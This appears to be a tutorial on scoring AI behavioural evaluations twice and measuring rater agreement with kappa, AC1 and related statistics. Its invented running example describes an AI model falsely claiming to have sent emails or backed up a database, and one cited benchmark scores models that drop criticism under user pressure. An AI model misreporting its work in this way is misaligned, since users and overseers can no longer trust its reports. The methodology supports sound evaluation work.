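# Inter-rater reliability in behavioural evaluations of AI models: kappa for failure events, correlation and mean absolute difference for numeric subscores

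## What is scored in a behavioural evaluation, and why score some of it twice?

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently separate raters score the same material. Medicine, psychology and linguistics have long needed to measure it, because a diagnosis, an exam grade or a label on a sentence depends partly on who gives it. The same is true of behavioural evaluations of AI models, in which a person or a model reads what the evaluated model did, decides whether it misbehaved, and often gives a numeric score for how badly.

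A behavioural evaluation places a model in a set of situations and records what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, contrast this with internal assessment, which examines the processes inside the model. They argue that practically all useful safety assessments are behavioural for now, because researchers cannot yet interpret model internals rigorously enough. They also separate capabilities (what a model can do if it tries) from propensities (what it tends to do). For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon but refuse to do so. A count of failures usually measures propensity.

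### From transcript to score

Each score normally applies to one transcript, the full record of a run: the user's messages, the model's replies, and any calls the model made to tools such as an email program. A scorer applies a written rule, called a rubric, to the transcript. The result can be a failure event, which is a yes/no judgement of whether the transcript shows a defined unwanted behaviour, or a numeric subscore, which is a number for one graded property, such as severity from 0 to 10.

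Suppose the unwanted behaviour is a false report of finished work. The rubric might define a failure as any claim by the model to have completed an action that the tool log shows it did not complete. It might base severity on the harm a user would suffer from believing the claim. A model that claims to have sent a lunch invitation, when the log shows an error, adds one failure to the count, with a severity of perhaps 2. A model that falsely claims to have backed up a database before deleting it also adds one failure, but with a severity of 9.

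Evaluations often derive the yes/no label from a numeric score. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates scenarios likely to bring out a behaviour the researcher specifies, then runs the target model through them. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and the headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or above.

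*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) has separate pass and fail criteria for each of its 904 scenarios. In one kind of scenario, the model has criticised the finances of a user's business, and the user responds by citing experience at a startup accelerator. The model meets a pass criterion if it maintains the criticism, and a fail criterion if it drops the criticism because of the claimed credentials, without new evidence. The judge checks the response against the criteria and scores it from 1 to 5, where a 4 or 5 counts as a pass.

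### The second score

Both projects used an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted to score another model's outputs, as the primary scorer. The primary scorer is the person or model whose scores produce the reported result. A failure rate from one scorer depends on both the model's conduct and the scorer's interpretation of it, and the rate alone is not enough to separate the two.

Differences between scorers can be large enough to change a conclusion. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the latter half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations to test whether four models would recognise that information was missing or answer with unwarranted confidence. At first, GPT-5.5 alone judged the answers. Afrasyab then gave the same 200 saved answers to four judges from four providers. The judges agreed only moderately, and leaving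 out the judge that shared a provider with the tested model changed which model looked least prone to overconfidence.

A second rater is another person or model who independently scores some of the same outputs. A blinded rescore is a new scoring of the same outputs by a scorer who can't see the first scores or anything that hints at the expected result. Afrasyab's study also included a blinded rescore, in which clinicians labelled 50 of the answers without seeing which model had written them or what any judge had decided.

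The same scorer can also do the rescoring, but this only tests whether that scorer is consistent. Gupta and colleagues had judge models score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal more. Even when a judge gives the same scores each time, another judge might score the same transcripts differently. For this reason, *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, written for medical researchers, treats checks within one observer and checks between observers as complementary.

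Scoring everything twice roughly doubles the work, so evaluators tend to rescore only a sample. Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts to check their judge, and Petrova and Burden had people rescore 50 scenarios.

The running example, which is invented, follows the same design. An evaluator collects 1,200 transcripts and looks for cases where the model falsely reports that it has finished its work. A primary scorer marks each transcript as failure or no failure and gives it a severity subscore from 0 to 10. A second rater independently scores a random sample of 200 transcripts in the same way.

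| Part of the evaluation | Transcripts | Scores available |
|---|---|---|
| Double-scored subset, drawn at random | 200 | Primary scorer and second rater |
| Scored once | 1,000 | Primary scorer only; 105 marked as failures |
| Total | 1,200 | |

Among the 1,000 transcripts with one score, the primary scorer marked 10.5% as failures. A stricter scorer might have marked 150 of the same transcripts and a more lenient one 70, and the single scores could not show which was closer to the truth. The 200 double scores are meant to provide some evidence about that.

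### Agreement, reliability, accuracy and validity

To know what the 200 double scores can show, we have to distinguish four ideas that people treat as the same in everyday speech. *Agreement* is the degree to which scores are identical. For example, the primary scorer and the second rater agree on a transcript's severity if both give it a 6.

*Reliability* is how well the scores distinguish outputs despite noise from the raters. In *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably. They define reliability as the variability between the things scored divided by the total variability of all the scores. *Normative Data of Dutch Idiomatic Expressions* illustrates the difference with two teachers who grade the same essays. Their grades never match but rise and fall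 together, so reliability is high and agreement is low.

Either agreement or reliability can be high while the other is low. Suppose one rater gives three transcripts severities of 2, 5 and 8, and the other gives them 3, 6 and 9. The raters never give the same score, but reliability is 9/9.5, or about 95%, because the differences between transcripts contribute a variance of 9 and the constant one-point gap between the raters contributes only 0.5. Now suppose the first rater gives 5, 5 and 6, and the second gives 6, 5 and 5. These scores are closer together, with one exact match and no gap above a point, but the estimated reliability is zero because the raters disagree about which transcripts are worse.

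The second pair of raters may be competent, but their three transcripts were too alike for any pattern to show through small disagreements. Reliability therefore depends partly on the material being rated, and *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* treats it as a characteristic of the population under study. A reliability figure from a varied set of transcripts does not carry over to a set in which nearly every transcript is harmless.

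*Accuracy* is how well a score matches a reference label, which is the label evaluators treat as correct. The reference label is usually a human judgement reached after review. If the reference label for a transcript is "failure" and the primary scorer marked "no failure", the primary scorer is wrong, whatever the second rater marked. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate.

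A judge's measured accuracy is only as reliable as the reference it is compared with. In Afrasyab's blinded sample, the four LLM judges passed between 66% and 84% of the answers. The stricter of two independent clinicians passed 52%, so all four judges were too lenient by that standard. The other clinician passed 70%, which is within the judges' range.

*Validity* is whether the rubric measures the behaviour the evaluator claims it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. They reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give an example where validity may be missing. Many safety tests describe a scenario and ask a model what it would do, but the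 written answer may be a poor guide to what an agent built on that model does with real tools. Even if two raters scored every such answer identically and correctly, the claim about the agent's behaviour would still lack support.

### How two raters can agree and both be wrong

Two raters can agree about false reports of finished work and both be wrong. In ten transcripts, the model writes that it has sent an email, but an error message far down the tool log shows that it has not. Both raters read the conversation and skip the log. They mark all ten as "no failure", so their agreement is 100% and their accuracy is zero. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, makes the same point about two witnesses to an event, who may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong.

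When two raters give a transcript different yes/no labels, exactly one of them matches the reference label. When they give the same label, they are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on *d* transcripts and are both wrong on *s* others, they have made *d* + 2*s* errors between them. Scoring the transcripts twice reveals *d*, but finding *s* requires reference labels. Agreement is therefore some evidence that both raters are right, but it doesn't prove it.

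The more often raters make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence of accuracy, and LLM judges share many mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, enough to reduce their statistical information to roughly that of 3.5 independent judges. Greater agreement also doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the rubric clauses on which five LLM judges most often disagreed. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more, but their agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

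Raters can also apply a rubric exactly as written and all be misled by it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, with wrong details planted in some agents' instructions. An early version of the study reported that agents hallucinated more when they could read all of their teammates' outputs, and took this as a sign that errors were spreading. In a later, unpublished revision of the experiment, the share of facts that a judge model flagged as contradicted likewise rose, from 0.289 to 0.554.

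That judge's instructions were to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent could therefore be flagged for correctly reporting a teammate's mistake, for example by writing "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Rodrigues had three judges from three vendors label the saved outputs again. They reproduced most of the increase (+0.20) when they counted every mention of a wrong value, but when they counted only values that an agent asserted as its own, the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Rodrigues withdrew the claim. Adding raters under the original rule would only have confirmed the false finding. The corrected figure is also provisional, because the new labels come from LLM judges and humans have not yet checked them.

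Raters can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In Petrova and Burden's check, people and the LLM judge gave similar overall scores but often cited different criteria. Their agreement on which fail criteria a transcript had met was only 0.11 by F1, which runs from 0 to 1.

### Why labels and numbers need different statistics

Two yes/no labels for a failure event either match or differ, so no disagreement is larger than any other. Artstein and Poesio give each item an agreement value of 1 if two coders choose the same category and 0 if they choose different ones, and percent agreement is the average of these values. Percent agreement needs correcting for chance, because two raters who both mark few failures will match on most transcripts regardless of what the transcripts contain. Cohen's kappa makes this correction by discounting the matches that the raters' own label rates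 would produce by chance.

Two raters who give a transcript severity subscores of 6 and 7 have a small difference of opinion, but scores of 0 and 10 suggest that one rater missed something or misread the scale. Percent agreement would count both pairs as mismatches. Numeric subscores need a statistic that reflects the size of the gap, such as the mean absolute difference, which averages the gaps and ignores their direction. They may also need a correlation, which shows whether two raters rank the transcripts alike.

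The choice can affect how closely the same scores appear to agree. Petrova and Burden compared their machine judge with the average of five human raters on each of 50 scenarios. The average gap was 0.54 points on the five-point scale, and 84% of scenarios were within one point. When they sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the human and machine categories matched for 70% of scenarios.

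Cut-offs are one source of such discrepancies. Under the threshold of 7 that Gupta and colleagues use, scores of 6 and 7 get opposite labels, while scores of 7 and 10 get the same label. When many scores are close to the cut-off, raters can therefore give similar scores but often disagree about whether a failure occurred.

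## How is Cohen's kappa computed for failure events?

When two raters each label 200 transcripts as failure or no failure, every transcript falls into one of four groups. In the running example, the counts are:

| | Second rater: failure | Second rater: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary scorer: failure | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Primary scorer: no failure | 4 | 178 | 182 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

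The raters gave the same label to 12 + 178 = 190 transcripts, so their percent agreement is 95%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects that figure for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, both as proportions. The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance.

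### Deriving the expected agreement

The expected agreement comes from the raters' own failure rates. The primary scorer marked 18 of the 200 transcripts as failures, a rate of 0.09, and the second rater marked 16, a rate of 0.08. If their labels were unrelated, the probability of both raters giving a transcript the same label would be the product of their rates for that label:

- both mark "failure": 0.09 × 0.08 = 0.0072
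- both mark "no failure": 0.91 × 0.92 = 0.8372

The sum is p_e = 0.844, so κ = (0.95 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) = 0.68. Chance alone would produce about 169 matches in 200 transcripts, and the raters achieved 21 of the 31 further matches possible.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Kappa can reach 1 only if both raters mark the same number of failures. Here one rater marked 18 and the other 16, so they disagreed on at least two transcripts, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.94.

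Percent agreement is hard to compare across studies because the chance level varies. Artstein and Poesio explain that the chance level depends on the number of categories and on how common each label is. Two people labelling at random would match half the time with two equally common labels, but only a third of the time with three. If both raters give one label to 95% of the items, chance agreement is 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* has an example in which one pair of observers agrees on 80% of subjects and another pair on 68%. The second pair agrees exactly as often as expected by chance, even though 68% sounds only a little worse than 80%.

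### What "chance" means, and the objection that raters do not guess

p_e can be pictured as the average agreement with the primary scorer if the second rater's 200 labels were shuffled at random among the transcripts. Each shuffle would keep the 16 failure marks but move them to arbitrary transcripts. Over many shuffles, agreement would average 84.4%.

Critics object that real raters do not assign labels by chance. If two raters read the same tool log and find that the email was sent, both have a reason to mark "no failure". The formula still counts about 167 of the 178 shared "no failure" labels as agreement expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio note that the assumption of independence behind this calculation has drawn much criticism.

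The objection is right that p_e does not estimate how often anyone guessed, so a kappa of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of the labels were considered and the rest were guesses. Kappa is still useful as a comparison with shuffled labels, because it shows whether the raters picked out the same transcripts, given how many failures each of them marked. But if two careful raters independently find that failures are rare, kappa does not count that agreement, although it is important. Kappa can therefore be low when failures are rare, even if the raters seldom disagree.

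The choice of chance model can greatly affect the score. An older coefficient called S assumes that raters acting by chance would use every label equally often. With two labels, this fixes p_e at 0.5, and the running example scores 0.90 instead of 0.68. Artstein and Poesio consider S problematic, partly because adding categories that no rater uses raises it.

### When the formula applies

In *Beyond kappa*, Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) describe the situation Cohen had in mind, in which two raters independently place the same subjects into categories that are mutually exclusive and cover every case. These conditions lead to several practical requirements for rating failure events.

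*The same two raters score every output.* The formula uses one failure rate for each rater. If five people share the work of the "second rater", it uses their combined rate, so transcripts scored by a strict person get the same chance correction as those scored by a lenient person.

This calculation assumes that the list of outputs is fixed in advance. If raters instead highlight each false claim they find in one long agent log, they can count the claims that both highlighted and those that only one did, but there is no definite number of places where neither saw a failure. Without that count, p_o and p_e can't be computed. Dividing the log into fixed units before scoring, such as one unit per tool call, makes the count possible.

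Cohen's kappa requires each rater to give each output exactly one label. A transcript can contain both a false report and a leaked password, so a single list of failure types would force raters to choose between them. A separate yes/no judgement for each type, with its own kappa, avoids this. Evaluators also need a rule for transcripts that a rater cannot classify, because dropping these removes the cases on which raters are most likely to disagree.

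*The raters do not influence each other.* A second rater who can see the primary scorer's label may defer to it, which raises p_o for reasons unrelated to the transcript. This requirement for the scoring process differs from the statistical independence that the formula uses as a hypothetical baseline. Good raters' labels should be strongly related, because they depend on the same transcript.

Banerjee and colleagues also report Irwig and Groeneveld's argument that kappa is inappropriate when a yes/no label comes from a cut-off on a continuous scale, as with *Bloom*'s threshold of 7 out of 10. Cases near the cut-off are hard for everyone, so raters tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Banerjee and colleagues describe an alternative, the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the underlying continuous judgements are related, assuming they follow a normal distribution. If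 raters have recorded numeric subscores, though, evaluators can compare those directly.

### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Three related coefficients suit designs that do not meet Cohen's conditions.

| Coefficient | Where expected agreement comes from | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own label rates | The same two raters score every output |
| Scott's pi | The two raters' pooled label rates | Two raters stand in for any pair of trained raters |
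| Fleiss' kappa | All raters' pooled label rates | Every output has the same number of ratings, often three or more, possibly from different people |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled labels, with a small-sample adjustment | Some scores are missing, the number of raters varies, or the scores are ordered or numeric |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between pairs of raters. If two of three raters mark a transcript as a failure, one of the three pairs agrees, so that transcript contributes one third. Artstein and Poesio point out that Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Like weighted Cohen's kappa, it can penalise large gaps between scores more than small ones.

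In the running example, all four coefficients round to 0.68 because the raters' failure rates are nearly equal. The coefficients differ when one rater marks many more failures than the other. Suppose two raters score 100 transcripts, and both mark the same 20 as failures and the same 60 as non-failures. If each rater alone marks 10 of the remaining 20 as failures, both have a failure rate of 30%, and kappa and pi are both 0.52. If the primary scorer alone marks all 20, the rates are 40% and 20%. Pi stays at 0.52, but kappa rises to 0.55 even though the raters' failure rates are further apart.

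The increase is small, but it is in the wrong direction for anyone who wants to report a failure rate. Banerjee and colleagues recommend starting any assessment of agreement by checking whether the raters use the categories at similar rates. For failure events, that means reporting both raters' failure rates next to kappa.

### How high is high enough?

Many reports interpret kappa with a set of verbal labels from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

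| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. The counts give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair".

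Other conventions use different cutoffs. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that values above about 0.75 are excellent, those below about 0.40 are poor, and those in between are fair to good. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold in computational linguistics. The running example's 0.68 is therefore "substantial", "fair to good" or barely acceptable, depending on the convention.

No single kappa cut-off suits every use, because the harm done by a disagreement depends on what the labels are for. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate is below 5%. The two raters' rates, 9% and 8%, are both above that limit, so their ten disagreements do not affect the decision. If the limit were 8.5%, the raters would reach opposite decisions, even if kappa were 0.94, the highest value their failure rates allow. If the developer instead wants to investigate each failure,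 it matters most whether the raters marked the same transcripts. Of the 22 transcripts that at least one rater marked as failures, both raters marked only 12.

### Checking published figures

A report that gives both percent agreement and kappa contains enough information for a basic check. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that the two figures imply:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ)

If this value does not fit the labels the raters used, the two figures probably come from different sets of items or different ways of counting a match.

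In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 LLM judges from nine providers with the reference labels in three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. For MT-Bench, people had compared pairs of chatbot answers and chosen A, B or a tie. Every judge's kappa on this benchmark was between 34 and 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and a raw agreement of 0.849. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about 1/3 for three balanced labels.

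With p_e = 1/3, chance correction does not explain the gap between 0.849 and 0.511. A raw agreement of 0.849 would give κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77, a drop of about 8 points rather than 34. For both figures to describe the same items, p_e would have to be 0.69, which would require one label to be far more common than the others.

The likely reason is the treatment of ties. Norman and colleagues calculate raw agreement only on comparisons where the human label is not a tie, whereas their kappa appears to cover all three labels. If chance agreement (p_e) is 1/3, a kappa of 0.511 implies that the judge matched the human labels on about 67% of all comparisons. On this estimate, leaving out ties accounts for about half of the gap, and kappa's correction for chance agreement accounts for the other half.

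Earlier results from the same benchmark fit this account. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported 66% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters with ties included and 85% without them. Leaving out ties reduced the number of votes from 1,343 to 859.

On RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two answers and the reference labels have no ties, chance correction explains nearly all of the difference between raw agreement and kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 0.956. With p_e = 0.5, that gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. When two raters use the labels at similar rates, chance agreement is lowest if all the labels are equally common, contrary to Norman and colleagues' claim that balanced labels raise it.

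Their advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is still sound, as long as both figures come from the same table of counts. An evaluator of failure events could make a similar mistake by excluding "unclear" transcripts from percent agreement but including them in kappa.

The study also shows that a judge's kappa on one benchmark is a poor guide to its kappa on another. On Landis and Koch's scale, Llama 3.3 70B had moderate agreement on MT-Bench (0.47), fair agreement on JudgeBench (0.28), which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers, and substantial agreement on RewardBench (0.77).

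Medical research shows a similar spread. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges. Raw agreement with human experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 (median 0.83) in the 13 studies they examined for it, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 (median 0.78) in the 10 they examined for kappa. The two groups contain different studies, so the difference between the medians doesn't measure chance agreement. With two equally common labels, a raw agreement of 0.83 would give a kappa of 0.66.

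The definition of a match also affected the results. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

The lowest kappa in the review, 0.591, comes from *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well language models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. A nurse and a physician compared two models' outputs in each of 49 cases, and an LLM judge's ratings matched their preferences 79.6% of the time. These two figures imply a p_e of 0.50, which is what two evenly used labels would produce, so the gap between them is not a good example of the effect of a dominant rating category, as Li and colleagues present it. If one label had been as common as "no failure" is in the running example, where p_e is 0.844, the same agreement would have given a kappa of about −0.3.

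## What does kappa mean when failures are rare?

Two raters who agree on 95% of transcripts can have a kappa of 0.90 or about zero. In the running example, the raters disagreed on 10 of the 200 transcripts. The primary scorer alone marked 6 of these as failures, and the second rater alone marked the other 4. Suppose those ten disagreements stay the same while the number of failures that both raters marked changes.

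| Both marked "failure" | Both marked "no failure" | Percent agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 95% | 50.0% | 0.90 |
| 12 | 178 | 95% | 84.4% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 189 | 95% | 94.2% | 0.14 |
| 0 | 190 | 95% | 95.1% | −0.02 |

Kappa falls because the expected agreement rises with the share of "no failure" labels, until 95% is no better than chance.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example from real examinations in which two examiners labelled 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), 52 of them "yes" and only one "no", and kappa was 0.18. With the matches rebalanced to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

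### The prevalence and bias effects

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe two indices that Byrt and colleagues proposed in 1993 for reporting alongside kappa. Let *a* be the number of transcripts both raters marked as failures, *d* the number neither marked, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one rater marked, and *N* the total:

- prevalence index: PI = (*a* − *d*) / *N*
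- bias index: BI = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

In the running example, PI is −0.83 and BI is 0.01. Putting them into the formula for kappa gives:

κ = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

A lopsided split between shared failures and shared non-failures increases PI², which lowers kappa by reducing its numerator and denominator by the same amount. A gap between the raters' failure rates increases BI², which raises kappa. This is why kappa exceeded Scott's pi earlier when one rater marked more failures than the other. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters agree on 40 "yes" labels and 20 "no" labels and disagree on 40 cases. Kappa is 0.17 if the disagreements split 20–20 and 0.24 if they split 35–5, although in the second table one rater says "yes" to 75% of cases and the other to 45%.

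The bias effect is small when the raters rarely disagree. In the running example, kappa would have changed by less than 0.01 even if one rater had made all ten of the unshared failure marks.

### Equally good raters, rarer failures

In the first table, the raters agree on fewer and fewer failures, so the table does not show the effect of rarity alone. To isolate that effect, we have to hold the raters' skill fixed. Suppose each rater marks 90% of true failures (a sensitivity of 0.90) and leaves 97% of non-failures unmarked (a specificity of 0.97), and that their errors are independent.

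| True failure rate | Percent agreement | Kappa | Share of a rater's failure marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.76 | 97% |
| 10% | 93% | 0.66 | 77% |
| 1% | 94% | 0.20 | 23% |

As failures become rarer, percent agreement rises while kappa falls. At a failure rate of 1%, 1,000 transcripts contain 10 true failures. Suppose each rater finds 9 of them but also wrongly marks about 30 of the other 990. The false alarms mostly land on different transcripts, so only about 9 of each rater's roughly 39 failure marks match the other's.

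If a developer cuts a model's rate of false reports from 10% to 1%, the same two raters' kappa will drop from 0.66 to 0.20, even though neither rater has become less accurate. Evaluators comparing models therefore can't use kappa to rank raters when the failure rates differ.

### Does a low kappa mislead?

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Kilem Gwet blamed the way kappa calculates chance agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, gives his argument that kappa's chance agreement can reach 1 but should never exceed 0.5. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* repeats the objection that kappa gives raters no credit for correctly finding that most cases are alike, and reports another criticism,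 that kappa underestimates agreement on the rare category.

The counterargument is that high agreement on ordinary transcripts is poor evidence that raters can recognise the unusual ones, which the evaluation is meant to find. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. The study collected 300 answers from GPT-4o-mini to questions about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as credit scores, and translated each answer into five other languages. Six LLM judges then answered yes/no questions about every version. On whether the answer was a refusal, Command-A's labels matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that such high agreement reflects how common one label is, not real reliability.

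Their figures are what a single "refusal" label among 1,800 would produce. There was no second refusal label for it to match, so the data could not show whether Command-A recognises refusals consistently. Gemini-2.5-Flash had almost the same raw agreement on refusals, 99.88%, but an alpha of 0.86. That closely fits one answer labelled a refusal in all six languages, plus one stray label. A single answer may therefore explain why one model appears to have no reliability and the other excellent reliability.

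Their comparison between judges is better evidence for chance correction. The six judges agreed 74% of the time on whether the English answers were safe, but alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, unlike the other judges. Anyone who saw only the 74% could have missed how differently the judges understood safety.

The running example partly supports both sides, but it does not support the claim that kappa greatly underestimates agreement on the rare category. The raters made 34 failure marks between them, and 24 were on transcripts both had marked as failures. That is a share of 0.71, compared with a kappa of 0.68. With one shared failure, the share is 0.17 and kappa is 0.14.

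The critics are right that kappa does not measure raters' skill, since it fell from 0.76 to 0.20 for raters who were equally good throughout. But the drop in kappa does reflect worse labels. At a 1% failure rate, more than three-quarters of each rater's failure marks were false alarms, which matters to anyone planning to investigate those transcripts.

One set of double scores may not be enough to distinguish raters who catch most failures from raters who miss most of them. Raters who catch 90% of failures would produce roughly the row with one shared failure and ten disagreements if 1% of transcripts were failures and they wrongly marked 3% of the rest. Raters who catch only 40% would produce roughly the same row if 3% of transcripts were failures and they wrongly marked 2% of the rest. Telling them apart requires reference labels and enough true failures to test the raters on.

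### PABAK, AC1, and positive and negative agreement

Critics of kappa have proposed several replacements, including the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) from Byrt and colleagues, which equals 2p_o − 1. This is the kappa the raters would have had if both labels had been equally common and both raters had used them at the same rate. With two labels, PABAK equals the older coefficient S, so the running example again scores 0.90. PABAK depends only on percent agreement, so it adds no further information.

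Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If *q* is the average of the two raters' failure rates, then:

AC1 = (p_o − p_γ) / (1 − p_γ), where p_γ = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

In the running example, *q* is 0.085, so p_γ is 0.156, compared with 0.844 for kappa's chance term on the same labels, and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet reasons that chance matters only when a rater is unsure and gives a random label. His chance term is largest, at 0.5, when the raters use both labels equally, and it shrinks towards zero as one label takes over. In effect, the formula treats lopsided labels as a sign that the raters seldom guessed. That may be true of experts looking at clear cases, but two raters who mark "no failure" out of habit may produce equally lopsided labels, and the formula would give both pairs the same small chance term.

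Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to report agreement on each label separately:

- positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 24/34 = 0.71
- negative agreement = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*) = 356/366 = 0.97

Here is how all five statistics change when the ten disagreements stay fixed:

| Failures both raters marked | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
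| 95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 0 | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

In the last row, the raters marked ten transcripts as failures between them and agreed on none, but AC1 is 0.95, slightly higher than when they agreed on 95 failures. For the raters of fixed skill, AC1 also rises from 0.76 to 0.94 as the share of their failure marks that are correct drops from 97% to 23%.

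Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to percent agreement when one label dominates. B has the same weakness, since it is 0.95 in the row with no shared failures. If the goal is a value close to percent agreement, it is simpler to report percent agreement itself.

Wongpakaran and colleagues prefer AC1, based on a study in which pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. In four of their comparisons, one clinician diagnosed a single patient out of eight or ten and the other diagnosed nobody. Kappa was 0 each time, and AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. One unmatched diagnosis per comparison is too little evidence for either number, although they treat these results as a success for AC1.

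Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, also recommend AC1 and suggest that it might always be the right choice, but their own data give a reason for doubt. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by design, with a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues say the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one. If so, the low kappa reflected a real problem, although its 95% confidence interval, from −0.71 to 1, was too wide to support a firm conclusion.

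AC1 also needs its own scale of interpretation. Wongpakaran and colleagues apply Landis and Koch's labels to it, so one set of diagnoses has "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this, because the two coefficients' values are not comparable.

### Why kappa approaches positive agreement

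Written in terms of the four counts, kappa is:

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

Suppose an evaluator keeps adding transcripts that both raters mark "no failure", so that *d* grows while *a*, *b* and *c* stay the same. If we divide the top and bottom of the kappa formula by *d*, the *bc* term approaches 0 as *d* grows, and (*b* + *d*)/*d* and (*c* + *d*)/*d* both approach 1. Kappa therefore approaches 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is positive agreement. In the running example, kappa is 0.679 with 178 shared non-failures, 0.703 with 1,780 and 0.706 with 17,800. *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives the same limit for tables where one of the two kinds of disagreement never occurs.

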